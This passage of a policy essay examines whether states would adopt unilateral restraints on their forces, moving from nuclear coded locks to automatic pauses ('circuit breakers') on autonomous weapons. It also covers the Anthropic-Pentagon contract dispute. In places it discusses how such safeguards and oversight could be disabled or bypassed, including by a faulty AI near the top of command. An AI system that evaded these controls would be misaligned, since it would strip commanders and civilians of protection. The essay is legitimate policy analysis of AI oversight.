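The disclosure did confirm that some weapons were useless without a code, which gave an enemy one more reason to attack the people and radios that would send it. But Soviet planners must already have assumed that American forces needed an order from somewhere. They learned little they could exploit, and knowing about the locks gave them some reason to worry less about a rogue American or German officer.

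Sharing the devices themselves is harder. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines when states help their rivals in this way. It argues that much depends on the technology as well as on relations between the governments. An official can explain the basic idea of a coded lock in a speech. A more complicated safeguard, built deep into a warhead, may require engineers from both countries to work together, because much of what they know isn't written down. The engineers need to trust one another, and they may reveal how their own weapons work.

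American decisions since the 1960s broadly fit this argument. In 1971 the United States offered lock technology to the Soviet Union, which developed a similar system. In the same decade the United States helped France through a method called negative guidance, in which French scientists described their work and the Americans told them when their approach was wrong, without handing over a design. When China asked for help in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared that the information would reveal too much about American warheads.

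A rival also has to decide whether to believe what it is told. Nobody in Moscow could inspect an American PAL, and the Minuteman case shows that even an assurance given in good faith might have been wrong. If Soviet officials had asked McNamara about those missiles, he would have told them that the locks were essential and in place.

### The exchange of 1991

The largest unilateral steps came at the end of the Cold War. In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union began to fall apart with thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across its republics. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range missiles. He also took nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines and ended the bombers' round-the-clock alert.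 Bush urged Gorbachev to do the same but didn't make the American steps depend on it.

Gorbachev responded on 5 October with similar promises. He said he would destroy nuclear artillery shells, short-range warheads and mines, remove tactical weapons from ships, and take bombers and about 500 land-based missiles off alert. The two presidents' announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The START treaty on long-range weapons, which they had signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate.

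The two governments could act quickly because they didn't have to agree on definitions or inspections. Without them, neither could be sure what the other had done, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. The steps also meant giving up little of military value. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so the US Army no longer needed nuclear shells to stop an invasion of West Germany.

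The withdrawals gave both presidents more control, because nuclear shells in depots near the front were among the easiest weapons to steal and the hardest to supervise, especially in a country that was breaking up. Ending the bomber alert is a better example of a leader giving up some readiness, but a president who had misjudged his rival could still have retaliated with the missiles that stayed on alert.

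### Checking one's own forces

A government can also look for weaknesses in its own forces without telling a rival what it finds. In the early 1990s a commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, carried out a fail-safe review of American nuclear weapons and their command system. It recommended locks for submarine missiles, and the navy fitted them later in the decade. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, and the danger that a missing code would prevent an urgent response looked much smaller than it had in 1962.

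Congress ordered another review in its defence legislation for 2022, this time with cyber attacks and new technologies among the main concerns. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigned for the review, wants every other nuclear state to hold its own. China or Russia could do so without admitting a fault, opening a base to inspectors or waiting for the United States. But a secret review reassures nobody abroad unless the government reveals something about the result. A state could announce that it had held a review and made changes, much as McNaughton announced the locks, and still keep the details secret.

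### When a restraint was acceptable

Across these cases, leaders most readily adopted restraints that kept weapons out of the wrong hands without limiting their own power to order a response. Kennedy's locks and the withdrawals of 1991 both did this. Commanders resisted restraints that could prevent a response if a message failed to arrive, which is why the Minuteman and submarine forces held out longest. A rival's consent mattered less than either concern. The United States locked its weapons in Europe before it knew what Moscow would do, because the locks were useful to Washington regardless.

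The wish to strengthen leaders' control doesn't explain every case. Britain turned down a restraint that would have strengthened its leader's control. SAC accepted working locks on its Minuteman missiles in the middle of the Cold War, but it seems to have done so chiefly to employ fewer crews. For about fifteen years before that, presidents apparently had less control over the Minuteman force than they believed, so they can't be said to have chosen the arrangement. Even when a leader orders a restraint, the people who have to work under it can quietly disable it.

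## Would states put automatic pauses on autonomous forces without a rival's agreement?

A government might put an automatic pause on its own forces without a rival's agreement if the pause would prevent more harm from accidents than it would invite from attacks. Its leaders would probably also insist on deciding when the pause ended. The evidence on how governments would behave is indirect and comes from limits that the United States and Britain already place on autonomous weapons, and from a dispute in which the Pentagon refused to let a supplier set such limits.

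### What one state gains and loses

Take a state whose rival has no breaker and won't agree to install one. Every year there is some chance that the state's own machines will start a runaway incident. A breaker would stop a share of these incidents, but the rival might use a pause to make an attack succeed. Adopting the breaker alone pays if:

chance of a runaway × share stopped × its cost > chance of an exploited pause × its cost

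Suppose, for illustration, that the state has a 2 per cent chance each year of a runaway costing 100 units, and that the breaker stops 80 per cent of runaways:

yearly saving = 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6

Suppose also that the rival has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of exploiting a pause, at a cost of 200 units:

yearly loss = 0.005 × 200 = 1.0

The state gains a net 0.6, so it should adopt the breaker. If the chance of an exploited pause is 1 per cent, the loss rises to 2.0 and the state should not adopt it. The break-even point is 0.8 per cent.

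The loss should include only the harm that the pause adds, so it should exclude cases where the rival would have attacked and won anyway. But false trips that nobody exploits still delay missions and wear out crews. If this harm amounts to 0.3 units a year, the break-even point falls to 0.65 per cent.

Nobody knows the real values, because there has been no flash war and no rival has yet faced a breaker that it could try to exploit. Small disagreements about the values can reverse the answer. A military staff that put the yearly chance of a runaway at 3 per cent instead of 2 would expect the breaker to save 2.4 units, and would recommend it even with a 1 per cent chance of exploitation.

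Changing the breaker's design may therefore help more than improving the forecast. If missile defences kept firing during a pause, and this halved the loss from an exploited pause to 100 units, the state should adopt the breaker at either level of risk.

### When the rival's choice matters

A rival's machines can also start a runaway, which would hurt both countries. Suppose a breaker on the rival's forces would save this state 1.0 unit a year even if this state did nothing, and the rival is in the same position. The table shows this state's yearly gain or loss compared with neither side having a breaker. It ignores anything a state might gain by exploiting its rival's pauses.

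| Yearly chance of an exploited pause (illustrative) | Only this state adopts | Only the rival adopts | Both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| 1% | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| 1.5% | −1.4 | +1.0 | −0.4 |

At 1 per cent, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each is 0.4 better off without a breaker, whatever the other does. Neither therefore installs one, although each would gain 0.6 if both did.

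With these figures, the prisoner's dilemma exists only when the chance of an exploited pause is between 0.8 and 1.3 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, each state gains by adopting breakers whether or not the other does. At 1.5 per cent, both states would be worse off with breakers than without, so a treaty requiring them would harm both.

The treaty that Brown, Gould and Hamilton proposed would help most in that middle range. Even there, each government would have to believe that the other's breaker was switched on. Software is hard to inspect, and a state that could cheat without detection would gain 1.0 instead of 0.6. A rival planning a deliberate attack could turn its own breaker off first.

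The table also assumes that each breaker stops only the incidents that its owner's machines would have started. If one side's breaker could end a whole exchange of fire, each government might wait for the other to accept the risk. That would be a game of chicken, in which each government would rather install a breaker than have neither side install one, but would prefer that the other do it.

Much of the public argument about competition concerns human approval of each action rather than automatic pauses. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that a rival who lets machines decide alone will act orders of magnitude faster than a force that waits for people. Its best evidence comes from cyberspace. According to an industry tracker it cites, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell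 from about a year in 2021 to less than a day in 2026.

Unlike human approval of each shot, an automatic pause doesn't slow a force until it is triggered. A state that drops human approval also has more to gain from automatic pauses, since more of its exchanges of fire would happen with no one able to intervene. The competitive argument against human approval therefore partly supports automatic pauses, as long as they are rare and hard to exploit.

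### Who controls the reset

The calculation so far treats the state as one decision-maker. In practice, a breaker would often need approval from the people it would restrain.

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) worries that perfectly obedient machines will replace officers and soldiers. Today, those officers and soldiers can question a strange order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. If machines replaced them, a hacker, a coup plotter or a faulty AI system near the top could take over a decisive part of the force, because nobody further down would resist.

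He describes three types of safeguard that nuclear states developed for a similar problem:

- Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders, for example because it checks codes.
- Containment limits how much of the force any single compromised person or system can reach.
- Soundness of command tests the orders themselves, by requiring a second person to agree or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

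Torges expects governments to adopt integrity and containment readily because both protect the commander's control. Governments often resist soundness of command because it constrains the commander, who usually has to agree to it.

An automatic pause could protect a commander's control or constrain him, depending on who must approve a restart. Suppose a drone swarm starts firing faster than its commander approved, and the pause stops it. If the commander alone can restart the swarm, the pause has protected his control, because the machines were doing something he hadn't ordered. But if he needs approval from a legislature, a judge or a foreign monitor, the pause has constrained him.

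A commander's authority depends on who sets the breaker's trigger as well as on how it is reset. He keeps that authority when the breaker enforces a limit he set on his own machines' fire, but a limit set by someone else may stop a large attack he intended.

An automatic pause that only national headquarters can reset shifts some control from front-line officers to political leaders. Coded locks on nuclear weapons had the same effect, and leaders generally wanted them more than commanders did. Ministers might similarly favour a pause that front-line officers would try to get round, especially if the officers expected to lose people while waiting for permission.

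Giving the leader control of the reset makes states more likely to adopt a pause, but the pause wouldn't restrain a leader who wanted to escalate or a plotter who had seized the leader's position. Requiring two people to agree on a restart would offer more protection, though by Torges's reasoning leaders would be less willing to accept it.

### What the Pentagon already requires

The United States has adopted something like a pause for individual weapons without waiting for a rival to agree. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

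This rule protects the commander's control, since he sets the limits. Unlike a circuit breaker, it covers each engagement separately, so every drone in a swarm could stay within its assigned time and area while the exchange as a whole grew out of control. A circuit breaker would have to track the combined actions of the entire force.

The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets if communications failed. These weapons attack only targets that a person has selected, and they could still attack those already selected after losing contact. The ban did not cover fully autonomous weapons, which choose targets without further human input and which senior officials could approve separately. For those weapons, the limits on time and area have to provide most of the restraint after contact is lost.

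The Cipher Brief's *breaking down our red october moment for ai* notes that the directive also requires thorough checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic tests. A breaker would be hard to test realistically because engineers can only simulate a rival's machines, not rehearse a crisis with the real ones.

Forces fighting under heavy jamming have reason to reject any rule that makes a weapon hold fire when it loses its link. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the drone's operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station and that it flew with no link to them. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. A pause triggered by lost contact would have ruled out the mission before launch. An expiry time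 or a boundary on the map would have allowed the flight, but might not have saved those civilians if the drone was still within its limits.

It isn't clear whether the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in 2026. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still called for an update to the definitions.

The department did revise a separate document, its doctrine on how American forces choose targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says officials approved the new version in April without announcing it. The doctrine foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems, but also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.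 A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

If the doctrine's forecast comes true, the people watching the machines may be too slow to stop them, which strengthens the case for an automatic pause.

Other American instructions discourage delay. On 5 November 2026, after a surge in unauthorised drone flights over American bases, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on counter-drone weapons. Officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

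The memo concerns slow approvals, which can endanger a base under attack, and does not directly apply to breakers. But if commanders kept the same kind of record for a breaker, it would list every false trip as a harm and have no entry for the runaways the breaker prevented. Officers would then see plenty of evidence against the breaker and almost none in its favour, even if it was preventing more harm than it caused.

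### Britain's argument about human target selection

In 2026, Britain debated whether a human should always choose the target. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

In May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that Britain had to be able to take humans out of the loop when necessary, because its adversaries would not accept the same limits. in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of the interview, says that he meant exceptional cases and saw no conflict with existing policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that other NATO countries were having similar debates, and that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators.

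Carns justified his request by pointing to a rival's behaviour, as the prisoner's dilemma would predict. He was asking to relax a safeguard only in an emergency, however, so it would stay in place the rest of the time. The same reasoning would support a breaker that ministers could switch off in wartime. But ministers would most want to switch it off during a crisis between nuclear powers, which is also when a runaway would do the most damage.

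The UK Ministry of Defence has continued to say that it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon", according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. In January it named 26 companies that will help develop software to speed up targeting decisions. In November Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force, and that weapons which select their own targets must allow for human involvement (UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*).

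Both positions can fit the same wording, because "context-appropriate" is flexible. A minister might think it enough for an officer to have switched on a gun that defends a ship against missiles. Practice could therefore change a good deal before the policy did.

Britain may also lack some of the information it needs to judge the value of an automatic pause. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. A government that doesn't count the people its weapons hurt by mistake will tend to underestimate how much harm a pause could prevent.

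A government might willingly install a pause under its own control but refuse an identical one that an ally could operate. Britain relies heavily on American military technology, and War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch". If Washington could disable British systems remotely, it would in effect control whether Britain's forces could resume operating. Pakistan had the same fear about American nuclear locks.

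### A supplier's limits and a missile attack

The clearest recent clash between the "always" demand and a limit on military AI was over a supplier's terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department in July 2025. The company barred the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In August, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, took charge of the Pentagon's AI work. He considered the company's terms too restrictive and began to renegotiate them.

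Michael tested the terms with a hypothetical attack. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, he asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in early December whether the company would refuse to help stop hypersonic missiles flying towards the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* dates the conversation to January and describes the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile.

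The two sides also disagree about what Amodei answered. According to people close to the administration, he said the Pentagon should contact Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of the contract the company proposed would have allowed missile defence.

Michael's own later account supports part of Anthropic's. On a podcast after the talks collapsed, he described a scenario in which a Chinese hypersonic missile left the United States 90 seconds to respond. He recalled the company offering an exception for that case, and another when he raised a drone swarm (SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*). Anthropic therefore probably did offer to allow missile defence at some stage, but Michael's account doesn't establish what Amodei said when Michael first asked him.

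If commanders had to telephone a company to lift an automatic restraint during a 90-second attack, someone outside the chain of command would control the reset and would probably be too slow to use it. An exception written in advance would let the defence fire without a call. Anthropic's version therefore meets the "always" demand for missile defence, at least on paper.

Michael still objected. He said he could not work from a list of exceptions because he couldn't "predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. Designers of a breaker face the same problem, because any list of actions that may continue during a pause will leave something out. But armed forces can at least amend their own list quickly, while amending a contract requires the supplier's consent, which they might not get in time.

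The Pentagon's case also rested on its dependence on Claude, which was already running on classified networks. Michael wanted a "reliable, steady partner" for the autonomous systems he expected. He thought autonomy carried little risk in shooting at an incoming missile in space or in using lasers to protect sleeping soldiers from drones. The department therefore asked suppliers to permit all lawful uses. *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes a statement by the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, that no company would dictate how it made operational decisions.

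A constitutional argument for this view is that civilian control of the armed forces means control by elected leaders and the officials they appoint. A company's executives are civilians too, but the armed forces don't answer to them.

Anthropic argued that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons without endangering soldiers and civilians. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who used to head the Pentagon's AI centre, called the company's limits reasonable. According to O'Brien, Shanahan thought the large language models behind chatbots were "not ready for prime time in national security settings".

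If they are right, removing the restriction from the contract would not have produced a weapon that always worked, because an unreliable model can fail to shoot when it should as well as shoot when it shouldn't. But models improve, so somebody has to decide when one is reliable enough. Anthropic wanted a say in that decision, and the Pentagon did not want to share it.

The immediate military stakes were less clear, and both sides were bargaining mainly over future decisions. Parnell said that the Pentagon did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's ban would have restricted it little at the time. Michael Horowitz, who had overseen policy on such weapons under President Biden, told the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to be a dependable vendor and that Anthropic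 feared misuse of its technology.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. The Pentagon gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept its terms, and threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, or to declare it a supply-chain risk. Amodei refused, pointing out that the first threat implied Claude was essential to national security and the second implied the company endangered it. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

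In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's supply chain designation of Anthropic. The military was then still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. On 27 August, Lin ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

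On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a different legal rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government. The company said it was considering seeking further review.

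The judges examined two ways a supplier might interfere with a weapon. Lin found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models already running in national security systems (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). The appeals court was concerned with limits the company might build in, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. Both findings could be correct, since a company that can't reach a deployed model can still build a restriction into the next version.

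A defence ministry would probably raise both concerns about a breaker built into a commercial AI model. It could reduce them by keeping the breaker separate, in simple code its own engineers could read, and by keeping control of the reset. It would also want to test every update before installing it.

Anthropic's restrictions banned certain uses altogether rather than pausing them automatically. The dispute shows that the Pentagon would strongly resist a restraint controlled by a supplier, but it is weak evidence about one that commanders could set and lift themselves. Directive 3000.09 suggests that the Pentagon finds a restraint commanders control easier to accept.

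### Diplomacy without a binding rule

No treaty is likely to require automatic pauses soon. The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. At a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, countries gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

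Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). States that want a breaker before 2028 will therefore almost certainly have to act alone or agree on one with a few others.

Even a binding result might not cover escalation. The experts' task is to work out how the laws of war apply to these weapons, and those laws mainly protect civilians and limit suffering. Two drone swarms could destroy each other over an empty sea and bring their governments close to war without breaking those laws.

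A rule on lost contact would be more relevant. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that the experts' latest report covers human control before and during a weapon's deployment. Once jamming cuts a drone off, it can follow only the instructions it was given before launch. He wants a treaty that holds states and manufacturers responsible for what happens after contact is lost. The pre-launch instructions could include a limit on how long a drone may keep attacking without contact, and a state could program that limit into its own drones today.

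The United States and China took a smaller step in September 2026. *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, reports that Xi Jinping and Trump agreed during Xi's state visit to set up a communication channel and a dialogue on AI. Diplomats can't use such a channel to stop an exchange that lasts 20 seconds. But if a breaker had already stopped one side's machines, officers could use the pause to ask what the other side was doing before deciding whether to reset it. The channel would have to connect, at any hour, people who knew what their forces were doing, and each side would need some reason to believe the other. The side that had paused could make the call even if its rival had no breaker.
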